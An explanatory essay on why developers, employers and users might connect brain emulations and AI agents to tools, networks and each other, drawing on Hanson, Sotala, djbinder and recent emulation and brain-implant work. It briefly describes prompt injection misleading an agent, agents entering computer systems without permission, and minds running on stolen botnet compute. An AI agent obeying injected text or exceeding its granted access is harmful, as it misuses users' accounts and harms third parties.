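# Incentives to connect emulated or AI minds to external tools and networks

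## What it means to connect an artificial mind to tools and networks

An artificial mind is a computer program that does work people otherwise do by thinking. Its makers and users often have reasons to connect it to databases, other programs, email and bank accounts, and the internet. These connections can make the mind more useful, but they can also expose its users, its makers and strangers to harm. The question of who has an incentive to make them arises both for emulations of human brains, which nobody has built, and for AI agents, which many firms now use. Even careful arguments about emulations are therefore thought experiments, while anyone can check claims about agents against events and measurements.

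A brain emulation (also called an "upload" or "em") is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, described the basic idea as scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way. The builders don't need to understand how the brain produces that behavior.

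*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outputs is a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write very much like the diarist, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that there was none.

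An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Most agents are built around a language model, which by itself produces only text. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, gives it a description of the available tools, detects when its output contains a request to use one, carries out the request and returns the result as text. This cycle repeats until the job is done. A tool is any outside program, database, device or service that a mind can use, such as a search engine. A connection is a link that lets a mind read from, or act on, something outside itself. Both definitions would also cover an emulated person.

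### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has emulated a human brain or is close to doing so. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people had fully checked only 104 neurons out of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it.

In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain, 86 billion, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. Much of the model was guesswork, as Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer*. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, roughly a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The simulation is evidence that hardware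 can run a network of that size, but it tells us very little about how to copy a person.

Most of the progress has come with small animals, especially the fruit fly. In 2024 a group at Berkeley published a model of the fly's brain with about 140,000 neurons, based on its connectome, the complete map of which neurons connect to which. The model is simple. It gives every neuron the same parameters, takes the strength of each connection directly from the map, and multiplies it by a single constant that the group found by trial and error (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). Even so, when the group fed simulated sugar signals to the taste neurons, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, and the model did not fly, learn or court.

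In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, joined this brain model to a virtual body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. The Decoder reported the claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model updates. A few neurons that carry signals from brain to body then set simple commands such as forward speed or turning. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The walking itself comes from controllers that already imitated real flies before Eon attached the brain model. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron should influence the body, and the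 model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

Within two weeks, Bing Wen Brunton's laboratory at the University of Washington showed that a virtual fly body can walk without a model of a fly's brain. Her team attached a model of a worm's nervous system to the body and trained the combination to walk using reinforcement learning (training that adjusts a system towards the actions that score well). The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports the result along with the view of another neuroscientist, Srinivas Turaga, that any random network attached in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 report on brain emulation, conceded that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The objection to crediting the brain model with the fly's behaviour is strongest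 for walking. It is weaker for feeding and grooming, because the Berkeley model had already reproduced the relevant brain activity without a body.

The map has since improved. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a complete wiring diagram of a male fly's central nervous system, published in September, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Enthusiasts soon posted videos of the virtual fly playing computer games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on one track and could not manage others. He also notes that any such map leaves out details, including the exact strength and delay of each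 synapse. The worm's nervous system has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its wiring diagram for decades, yet nobody has managed to emulate its activity. Davy Deng, a doctoral student interviewed in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, infers that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain.

Forecasts for emulating the human brain vary. Schons thinks a first human emulation is likely within a few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives much the same figure, but Schons and an Allen Institute scientist worked on the same 2025 report, so the two forecasts are hardly independent. Estimates also differ for the next step, mapping a mouse brain. Schons sees a path to doing this in about five years for $100 million, while the McGovern Institute cites estimates of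 10 to 15 years.

### AI agents in use

Agents are ordinary commercial products by comparison. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents said their organisations were scaling agents that write software.

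Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*, which covered all kinds of AI, not only agents. About 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. They did expect effects in the next three. Some firms that connect AI systems to their data and accounts do so because they expect a benefit, before they have seen one.

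### What different connections permit

Connections can be roughly ordered by how much they let a mind do. The most limited kind lets it only read data, as when an assistant searches a calendar for a free afternoon. An assistant that can also run code might write a short program to average a column of household expenses and run it in an isolated environment. Changing files goes further because the effects persist, and renaming ten years of holiday photographs may be hard to undo. An agent with access to accounts can send email from its user's address or move a dental appointment, and other people will take its actions for the user's own. An agent that can spend money can buy a train ticket with a stored card. The most powerful kind of connection lets an agent obtain more computing power, for example by renting a cloud server for an hour to convert a home video that is too large for the user's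 laptop.

Because an emulated or AI mind is itself software, it could in principle use extra computers to run faster or to run more copies of itself, whereas a person who buys a second laptop does not think any faster.

The order is only rough. Code that runs on a machine with internet access can do most of the other things on the list, and an agent that can read a user's email can often reset the passwords to the user's other accounts. Even reading is risky, because a web page may contain text that the agent mistakes for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. The agent may then misuse its other connections.

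Firms seem to grant the weaker connections more readily. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. It found that 83% of their organisations used agents for internal tasks such as searching for knowledge and summarising documents, while 21% let agents initiate financial transactions and 19% let them sign and execute contracts. Only 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because EY is a consultancy with an interest in selling advice on such matters and the leaders were describing their own organisations, but the gap between internal tasks and financial transactions is large enough that the overall pattern still holds.

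### Who gains and who carries the risk

The developer of an artificial mind gains from connections because a system that can do more is easier to sell. The paying user gains the finished work. To get it, the user may have to give the agent personal information, accounts or payment details, and permission to make decisions, as National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* points out. The two parties' interests overlap a good deal but are not identical. If an agent books the wrong hotel, the user loses the deposit, while the developer may lose only that customer.

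The mind itself may have a stake in being connected, if it has preferences. An emulated person has them almost by definition, since a program that behaves as the original would will ask for news and the company of friends if the original would have. Whether trained AI systems have preferences is an open question. An agent's request for a tool is poor evidence that it wants one, because its training may have rewarded such requests. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say that acceptable AI development should avoid both creating AI systems that threaten humanity and mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration. Restricting connections to avoid the first danger could lead to the second, because cutting a mind off from the network may protect people but is also a kind of solitary confinement if the mind has interests of its own.

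Third parties also bear risk, though neither the developer nor the user has to ask them before making a connection. They include the people whose letters sit in an inbox that an agent reads, and the owners of the computer systems that AI agents entered without permission in 2026. Some writers would address the problem at its source by letting the AI only advise and leaving all action to a person.

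### Amdahl's law

Several arguments for connecting a mind turn on speed, and a piece of arithmetic from computer design governs them. Gene Amdahl, an American computer architect, argued in 1967 that adding processors to a machine does less good than one might hope, because some part of the work always has to proceed one step at a time. Take a job that lasts one unit of time, and suppose that a share f of it can go s times faster. That share now takes f/s. The rest, 1 − f, takes as long as it ever did. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

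1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a report takes someone ten hours, nine spent thinking and writing and one spent waiting for a colleague to send figures, so f is 0.9. An emulation of that person running at 100 times natural speed would do the nine hours of work in 5.4 minutes but still wait an hour for the figures. It would finish in 65.4 minutes, about 9.2 times faster than the person. Even an infinitely fast emulation could be only 10 times faster, because it would still have to wait the hour.

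Now suppose a link to the colleague's database turns half of the waiting into work the emulation can do at its own speed. The job drops to 35.7 minutes and the gain rises to about 16.8. The same change would save no time for a person working at ordinary speed, since half an hour of searching takes as long as half an hour of waiting. So the faster a mind runs, the more its owner can gain by connecting it to whatever it would otherwise wait for. Users have the same reason to remove approval steps, where a person must agree before the system acts, because that person soon becomes the slowest part of the job.

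The law applies only to a single job with fixed steps. A mind waiting on one job can work on another, so total output may rise by more than the formula suggests. Software can also be slower than a brain. The Fudan model ran 120 times slower, and an emulation at that speed would be the slowest part of almost any job.

### How a connection changes what a mind can do

Apart from speed, a connection can affect capability in three ways, which differ in how long the gain lasts and which system gets it. The simplest is help with the task at hand. A language model that is bad at long multiplication gets the right answer by passing the numbers to a calculator, but without the calculator it is as bad at multiplication as before.

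A connection to tools can also help train a model. A developer can let a model attempt thousands of programming problems on a working computer, and use reinforcement learning to make it more likely to write code that runs correctly. The improvement remains after the developer disconnects the computer, because training has changed the model itself. To learn from practice in the same way, an emulation would need the brain's capacity to change with experience. Eon Systems lists learning among the things its emulated fly largely lacks.

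Finally, a connected mind can earn money or do research that helps build the next system. A developer can sell an agent's services, buy processors with the revenue and train a successor on them. The successor is more capable even if the original agent learned nothing.

Some of these effects are easier to measure than others. A researcher can test whether a tool helps with a task by running the same model on the same problems with and without it. Isolating the effect of training experience requires two otherwise similar training runs, which are expensive. The effect through money and research is the hardest to measure, because many factors influence a developer's revenue and the quality of its next model.

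The worm that walked in a fly's body is a useful warning that an ability may not reside in the mind that appears to have it. An agent that books a flight without a hitch may owe its success to the model, or to a harness and a booking service that leave little room for error. Brunton's way to tell is to connect a different mind to the same attachments.

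## An emulated worker with a fast link to computers

No one has ever employed an emulated worker, so any claim about what such an employer would want rests on assumptions. Robin Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, set out some early ones in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that engineers would learn to copy a brain into a computer before anyone learned to write human-level AI. He thought this order was possible because they could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks.

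Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide, but that even very crude eyes and fingers might let it write novels or do mathematics for a living. An upload therefore needs some connection to do any work. It is less clear how much additional connection an employer would pay for.

### Copying and wages

Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with all of her training but without her possessions, spouse or job. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends largely on whether a contract lawyer's wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above that minimum, the copy could borrow the money for its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.

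So she keeps agreeing to be copied, and the number of contract lawyers grows until the wage has fallen nearly to her minimum. Other lawyers can't stop this by refusing to copy themselves, because a few willing uploads are enough, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep wages up. Many of the original lawyers lose their work, and copies of her make up much of the profession.

The least an emulated worker would accept might still be well above the cost of running her. Hanson expected selection to close most of that gap, because investors would prefer to lend to capable uploads who accept very little. Those uploads would be the most likely to repay, so they would multiply fastest. Living standards would stop falling at the point where a further cut would reduce a worker's output so much that she could no longer cover even her reduced costs. Hanson did not expect uploads to become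 as poor as possible, because they would keep any leisure that improved their work enough to cover its cost.

In a competitive market, the owner of the hardware has almost no margin, which makes a fast link to other computers attractive. Suppose, with invented figures, that an emulated lawyer costs $10 an hour to run and drafts one contract an hour, and that competition has pushed the price of a contract down to $10. A cheap link to a legal database lets her draft 1.2 contracts an hour on the same hardware. The first firm to install it makes about $2 an hour on each lawyer. Then its rivals install it too, the price falls to about $8.33, and any firm without the link loses $1.67 an hour on every lawyer it runs. By then the gains go to the people who buy contracts, and firms keep the link because they would lose money without it.

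Hanson expected uploads on low wages to have fewer computer aids than well-paid humans. When labour is cheap, employers use more of it and spend less on equipment for each worker. This seems right for lathes and laboratories but is less convincing for software, because uploads and software run on similar hardware, and whatever makes one cheap also makes the other cheap. If a database needs a thousandth of the hardware that an emulated lawyer needs, it pays for itself once it raises her output by more than a thousandth.

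### The employer called "The Boss"

*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, goes further than Hanson and questions whether an economy of emulated people would exist at all. The person who started the thread also wrote most of it, as notes towards a case that others could attack. The writer distinguishes several parties who might control an emulation, including scientists who want to observe it, a person running an upload of himself, and an outsider who wants to make money from its work. The outsider, whom the writer calls "The Boss", is the relevant case here.

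The Boss wants more work from each emulation, more attention to the paid task, and no stoppages caused by regulators and protesters. The writer infers that The Boss will give the workforce high-speed connections to other computers and to any sensors relevant to the job. People put information into computers by typing, speaking and drawing, which is slow and somewhat inaccurate, and they can take in much more than they can send out. An emulation need not have that bottleneck. If its links were fast and reliable enough, the writer suggests, it would make more sense to measure the combined ability of the emulation and its software than to treat them as separate.

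The writer then argues that if The Boss can edit the emulation, The Boss can change what it finds pleasant or remove parts that don't help with the job. After enough edits, the worker becomes what the writer calls a neuromorphic system, which uses brain-like parts without reproducing a person. This also suits The Boss, who would rather have no ethical obligation to the worker and be able to switch it on and off at will. So if emulations are easy to alter, altered minds will replace faithful ones almost as soon as the faithful ones exist.

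Salamon made a similar point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, where she described emulation as "not a stable resting point". Even Hanson agreed that the era of uploads would end once people could modify brains substantially. He disagreed with the thread's writer about how long that would take, and thought the era might last a long time, at least as fast uploads experience it.

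Each step in the argument from a fast link to an altered mind needs its own support. The step about focus is weaker than it looks, because an employer can get a focused worker without editing her mind. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes a method, credited to Shulman, in which the owner saves a copy of the worker while she is rested and motivated, runs her until she begins to tire, then deletes her and starts the saved copy again. The worker loses whatever she learned during the shift, so the method suits routine work best. Most people would find it horrifying, but Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who regard such a deletion as not much worse than drinking too much at a party and forgetting it.

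Switching workers on and off doesn't require editing their brains either. So the Boss's reasons to alter a brain are to make it more able and perhaps to escape the obligations of employing a person.

### How much time a link can save

The case for the link itself is stronger, and it depends heavily on speed because of Amdahl's law. In an illustrative example, a job takes a person 100 hours, including 20 hours of waiting for software that runs at ordinary speed. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person does the other 80 hours of work in about five minutes but still waits 20 hours, so it finishes the job only about 5 times faster than the person. If better connections turn 19 of those waiting hours into work the emulation can do at its own speed, only one hour of waiting remains. The emulation then finishes in about 66 minutes, about 91 times faster than the person. The connections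 have multiplied its output by about 18 without making it think faster.

A faster link can remove most of the 20 hours of waiting if they are spent typing commands, moving files and queueing for access. It can't shorten computation, such as a long engineering simulation, and for that The Boss has to buy a faster computer. Hanson wrote that computers would seem slow to a fast upload, so fast uploads would find them less valuable and use them less, though still a lot. His prediction is compatible with the thread's, because a fast emulation would have little use for slow programs but its employer would pay well for quick ones.

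Speed also affects where the tools should be. If a message takes a twentieth of a second to reach a distant server and return, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a person experiences the delay as 50 seconds. A database in the same building would serve it much better. Speed is therefore a much stronger reason to link an emulation to nearby machines than to connect it to the internet.

### Closer connections than a keyboard

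An emulation that works through a simulated screen and keyboard still uses a computer the way a human office worker does, however fast that equipment runs. Sotala considered what a digital mind might gain if new abilities could become part of the mind itself.

One possibility is a new mental module, a part of the mind that specialises in one kind of information. Sotala takes up the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code as the visual cortex perceives objects. A blue cup reflects different wavelengths under yellow light and under red light, yet we see it as blue in both because the visual system picks out what stays the same. We have to do the equivalent for code by slow, conscious reasoning. A mind with a codic cortex might see at a glance that two programs calculate the same series of numbers, even if they use quite different methods.

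Skills might also move between minds. If engineers can separate the part of a mind that holds a skill from the rest, one worker could learn the skill and the others could install it. At the extreme, a whole population would rely on a few shared skill modules, and each member would learn very little for itself. The Boss could get some of this benefit by copying people. An employer who needs a thousand Portuguese-speaking accountants can find one and make a thousand copies. Transfer is more valuable when a job needs a combination of skills that nobody has.

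Communication could improve too. People can't understand speech or text beyond a certain speed, and they misunderstand each other because they attach different concepts to the same words. Copies of one mind would start with nearly the same concepts, which could reduce these misunderstandings. Digital minds might also send far more information than speech can carry, and might link directly to one another.

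According to Sotala, faster thinking needs better hardware and copying needs enough hardware to run the copies, while nearly all the other advantages depend on minds being easy enough to modify. He expected uploads to be harder to modify than an AI, whose designers can build it to be understood. Without modifying an emulation, The Boss can give it better software to use but not a codic cortex.

A contract-reading module built into the lawyer's mind would stay with her when the link goes down, unlike an outside database, so her employer could cut some of her connections without losing much. An employer who can alter minds may therefore need fewer permanent links than one who can't.

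### Are emulations easy to alter?

The thread's writer had good reasons to think so. A surgeon can reach only parts of a living brain, and damages it on the way in. An engineer with an emulation could make any neuron fire at any moment, or change how many receptors a cell has for a particular chemical, which could change what the emulation enjoys and what hurts it. In a living brain, new tissue would have to grow into a tangle of long nerve fibres, but in software an engineer could write the new connections directly. The writer also argues that an emulation would survive the removal of parts, since stroke patients often keep much of their ability after losing a small piece of brain. Schons also counts ease of manipulation among the main scientific attractions of emulations.

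All this shows that an emulation would be easy to change. But the argument in The Boss depends on improving the emulation, which requires knowing what to change. That is a problem in Hanson's scenario, where uploads arrive first precisely because copying a brain requires so little understanding of how it works. The same ignorance that kept people from writing an AI would keep them from improving the upload. Hanson thought people would instead add things to the outside of the mind. He noted that evolution mostly did the same, leaving old parts of the brain alone and wrapping new ones around them.

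In a recent LessWrong post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder (2026) gives more specific grounds for doubt. djbinder separates the second-to-second signalling of neurons from the rules by which they change over hours and days. The signalling seems robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can still think and speak, but the rules of learning seem delicate. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, lack of sleep badly impairs memory, and changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. On this view, the thread's evidence from strokes concerns the more robust signalling, and an edited worker might do well for an afternoon but become a different and perhaps useless person over the following year. djbinder adds that making someone substantially cleverer is a much bigger intervention than any of the changes above, and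 that its effects would be hard to interpret.

The thread's answer to this is trial and error. An engineer could run tens of thousands of experiments, or billions, and learn what each part of the brain does without starting from a theory. Sotala describes the same approach, in which owners put thousands or millions of modified copies through long tests and delete the failures. The thread's writer expected such experiments to be very inexpensive. But on djbinder's central estimate, an emulation costs about $40,000 an hour to run, so ten thousand one-hour trials would cost $400 million, and an hour is far too short to reveal a slow change in personality. Each trial would also use something that behaves like a person and may well be one.

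Trial and error would be cheap only if hardware were much cheaper than djbinder expects, so the weakest premise in The Boss's argument is that emulated brains are easy to alter. The case for the fast link doesn't depend on that premise. The harder a brain is to alter, the more an employer has to rely on outside software to get extra work from it.

### Theft, law and refusal

A connection to outside computers may also expose an emulated worker to attack. Someone who breaks into the computer running the emulation could copy it or tamper with it. Hanson warned that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could turn it into millions and use torture to make them work. He therefore expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid. They might prefer physical bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct, and hesitate to travel as data without strong encryption.

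*The Perils and the Promises of Mind Uploading*, an essay from IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of emerging technology, compares an uploaded mind to money in a bank. Money is also data on a network, and people mostly trust institutions to protect it, although thefts happen. The comparison supports connecting uploaded minds to networks up to a point, since most people accept the risk of theft for convenience. But a bank can refund stolen money, while a person whose mind was stolen would have to live with knowing that someone else had copies of her.

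The employer would also lose less than the worker if a copy were stolen. The Boss would face a new competitor and perhaps a lawsuit, while the copy itself may face years of abuse. An employer who decides alone how much to spend on security will therefore tend to spend too little. One option is to put the useful software on the same isolated machine as the emulation, which is also where a fast emulation works best. That would protect against many outside attacks, but not against The Boss or a dishonest employee with a key to the building.

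In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) raised the same issue for whole societies. They concluded that the danger of emulation probably depends in part on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their processors' time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if thieves can easily steal that time. They thought that publishing the technology openly would make it safer if computers were secure, but might make it more dangerous if they were not. They leaned tentatively towards the optimistic view.

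Sotala's paper estimates how many digital minds could run on stolen processor time. He took a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, about as large as the biggest then known, and assumed that each machine was 100 times faster than a 2012 home computer. A digital mind that needed 10¹³ operations a second could run about 12,000 copies of itself on it. That speed may suit an efficient AI, but djbinder estimates that one emulation would need between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the whole botnet could not run even one. A pirate with a stolen mind would therefore need a data centre. Mass piracy and Hanson's mass employment of emulated workers both become realistic only when hardware is cheap, so the danger of connecting emulations would grow along with the profit.

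Laws might also restrain The Boss. Hanson expected voters to be alarmed by competition from machines with strange values, and thought governments might forbid uploading or restrict copying. He preferred a tax to compensate those who lost out, partly because a ban in one country would only move the work elsewhere. A law that protected faithful emulations but not altered ones could make matters worse by giving The Boss a reason to edit workers until they no longer legally counted as people, even though they might suffer just as much as before.

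The worker may protect herself by refusing to let anyone alter her, but in a market with copying this won't protect her job, because The Boss needs only one capable person who agrees. Most lawyers can't hold up wages in Hanson's example for the same reason. A rule requiring consent would therefore leave The Boss with plenty of volunteers, all copies of the same few people, and a limit on copying would probably constrain employers more. Hanson thought it likely that someone would use the equivalent of drugs or even torture to make uploads more pliable if such methods worked, but he suspected that ordinary human values vary enough for employers to find willing workers without them.

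Some emulations would want to be improved. The thread's writer expected any emulation with some control over its own make-up to at least consider it. Sotala gave reasons for caution even when the emulation wants the change. An emulation distressed by the death of friends might edit itself to believe they were still alive, and then might no longer want to correct the delusion. A careful emulation would test a change on copies first, but this has the same costs and moral problems as other trial and error.

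### Competition from AI

The argument so far depends on emulated workers being worth employing. djbinder argues that they probably never will be, because AI built for the purpose will do the same work for far less money.

The main problem is memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and an emulation that can learn has to track the state of each one. Holding all this in fast memory would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 processors, which are standard AI chips, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. djbinder's central case is 20,000 processors at $40,000 an hour.

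Such an emulation would also be slower than the one in the illustration above. The software has to update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the processors have to finish each step before any can begin the next. At 5 times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds. Calculation takes about 11 of these, which leaves about 9 for exchanging signals. At 10 times human speed, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for the calculation alone. At 100 times, a step would have to fit into about the time a signal takes to cross the network and return, and 1,000 times is impossible on this kind of hardware.

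At 5 times human speed, the 100-hour job takes the emulation 36 hours without the better connections and 20.8 hours with them, so they make the work about 1.7 times faster instead of 18. The owner would still have a strong incentive to add them, because the processors cost $40,000 an hour even while the emulation waits, and the connections would save about $600,000 on this one job. But the job would still cost more than $800,000, while a senior professional at $200 an hour would do it for $20,000. Hanson's spiral of copying and falling wages could not begin at these prices, because the human wage is already far below the cost of running a copy.

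Cheaper hardware could eventually remove this obstacle. djbinder estimates that an hour of emulated work costs 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's work. Assuming the price of computing halves every two years, that gap would close in about 11 to 15 years. Cheaper processors would not close the cost gap between emulations and AI in the same way, because they make AI cheaper too. The 20,000 processors that run one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. An AI system can write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while the emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour.

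Engineers might train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, which djbinder accepts could greatly reduce the cost. But a network that faithfully imitates a person also reproduces the parts of human thinking that are inefficient for office work. Nobody knows whether the imitation would stay accurate over months.

These estimates are rough. djbinder used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, extensively for the calculations, and some of the assumed savings, such as deleting weak synapses, have not been properly tested. Hardware designed for emulation might also do much better than processors designed for AI. But even if the cost estimate is ten times too high, an emulated hour would still be more expensive than a professional's, and the gap with AI is larger. The conclusion is more likely to fail because of what it assumes AI will be able to do. Hanson's scenario required human-level AI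 to be harder to build than an upload. Uploads now look unlikely to come first, because AI agents are already on sale, while the largest detailed map of human brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre.

If djbinder is right, employers of AI have almost the same incentives as employers in this case. An AI system is also software that its owner can copy, so competition can push the price of its work towards the cost of running it, and a useful link can again become essential to firms. An AI system also comes close to what The Boss wanted from an altered emulation, since its maker can retrain it, its user can switch it off, and no law treats it as a person. The thread's writer noted in passing that forms of AI not based on the brain might become dominant first.

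A few emulations might still be worth their cost because a client wants a particular person, such as a surgeon whose judgement he trusts or a founder who knows why her firm made a decision 30 years ago. Their owners would have strong reason to give these emulations fast access to files and instruments, but much less reason to alter their minds, because the client wants that specific person.

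## Linking minds to each other through an artificial extension of the brain

An emulated lawyer with a fast link to a database can look up what people have written down, but she has to ask her colleagues for the many things they know and haven't recorded. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagined removing the need to ask by joining two or more brains so closely that signals pass between them as they do within one brain. Each mind could then consciously recall anything that the others can, and they called the result a coalesced mind. The link could range from an occasional exchange of information to a connection so complete that only one stream of conscious thought remained.

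Linking minds through an artificial extension of the brain is a bigger step than copying a skill from one digital mind to another, because the linked minds go on sharing what they learn. Nobody has joined two people's minds in this way, and Sotala and Valpola acknowledged leaving out many practical details.

### Why two minds might want to link

The main example is an economist who links with a physicist. Suppose something in physics resembles a puzzle in economics, but only someone with deep knowledge of both fields would notice. The physicist could explain the idea if either of them knew it was worth explaining, but neither does. A database wouldn't help, because the economist wouldn't know what to look up. If the two were linked, the physicist's knowledge might come to the economist's mind when it was relevant, as his own memories do.

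Finding parallels between fields is probably the best practical reason to link minds, because ordinary communication does it badly. A language model trained on both economics and physics is now a partial substitute, since an economist can describe a puzzle to it and ask for parallels in any field. But the model can draw only on what physicists have written down.

A mind might also want to attend to several things at once. People following a basketball may fail to notice a man in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Someone who made a copy of herself and linked with it in the right way might notice the gorilla while still following the ball.

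Linking could also end free-riding. If 500 residents want to stop a new road, each can reason that one more evening of handing out leaflets will hardly matter, and stay home, hoping the others will go. Residents whose minds had coalesced would have no reason to free-ride, because the group's goal would be their own. They would also know which streets the others had already covered.

Finally, two minds might link to prove that they are committed to the same goal. But each has to open itself to the other before it can see whether the other is honest. Sotala and Valpola warned that someone could build a flawed mind to plant in an enemy's group. For most joint projects, a contract would be safer, and the partners could leave when the project ended.

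Other motives are social. Someone who can hardly picture things in her head might be curious about what a vivid imagination feels like. Lovers or close friends might link minds to express loyalty, and parents might want to pass on their experience and values to their children more fully than they can by talking.

The people who have accepted brain implants so far have had a mixture of reasons. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, was the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. He wanted to do more for himself, including playing video games, and hoped to help other patients. He also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg, according to Vance in *The Merge*. Another Neuralink patient, who had lost his speech, phoned his wife using a synthetic voice driven by his implant. But a paralysed person has far more to gain from brain surgery than a healthy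 person does, so we can infer little from these cases about how many healthy people would agree to it.

### Three ways to join two brains

The most direct method would connect two living brains with something like the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. When surgeons cut this bundle, the halves seem to become two minds, each with its own knowledge and attention. Sotala and Valpola inferred from this that connecting two brains might produce a single mind with access to both sets of memories. But that mind could probably attend to only one thing at a time. If someone later cut the connection, each person might lose access to whatever the other knew, so an economist linked to a physicist would have to do all his thinking about physics while connected.

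They preferred to give each person an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that works as one with the biological part. They expected the brain and the device to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to learn to use each other's signals. After that, two people could link their devices. If all exocortices used a common format, strangers might link immediately, much as two strangers who have each learned French can talk at their first meeting. People who want to attend to many things at once could also use an exocortex to keep several streams of thought apart while storing what each learned in a shared memory.

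The exocortex might also lead gradually to uploading. As the biological brain aged, the device could take over more of its work, until the person existed mostly or entirely in the device. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) also discussed replacing the brain part by part, and thought people would probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems.

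The third method links complete emulations. If Albert and Bob run on the same computer, connecting one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's may be no different from connecting two of Albert's. This avoids surgery, but someone still has to decide which neurons to connect. Albert and Bob have learned different associations, so a signal that means "grandmother" in one brain may mean nothing in the other. Two recent copies of Albert would be much easier to link, but they would have less new information to share.

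Sotala and Valpola expected the exocortex to arrive before full emulation, because medicine would pay for much of the necessary hardware whether or not anyone wanted an exocortex. The money has arrived, and Neuralink alone announced a $650 million funding round in June 2025, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The hardware is still very far from what Sotala and Valpola described.

### How wide the link would have to be

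The corpus callosum contains 200 to 250 million axons, the long fibres that carry signals from one neuron to others. Sotala and Valpola thought that linking two minds would take a similar number of connections, or at least millions. The implant they cited, from a 2006 study, had 96 electrodes, so the corpus callosum has 2.1 to 2.6 million times as many connections.

According to *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays*, Neuralink's current implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, and a device from Precision Neuroscience that rests on the surface of the brain also has 1,024 electrodes. In June 2026, Paradromics announced the first implantation in its long-term clinical study (Paradromics, 2026). That device has 421 electrodes, as Fromson reports in *University of Michigan implants first-in-human Paradromics wireless brain-computer interface*,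 and the full system can combine four of them, for a total of 1,684 electrodes.

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, which still leaves a gap of between about 195,000 and 244,000 to one. Even a link with a million connections would need nearly 1,000 times as many electrodes. The number of electrodes in a single implant grew about elevenfold between the 2006 study and Neuralink's first patient in January 2024. At that rate, it would take roughly another 50 years to reach a million and more than 90 to reach 200 million. Two devices are very weak evidence of a trend, but Sotala and Valpola's remark that the problem was merely one of scaling up looks optimistic.

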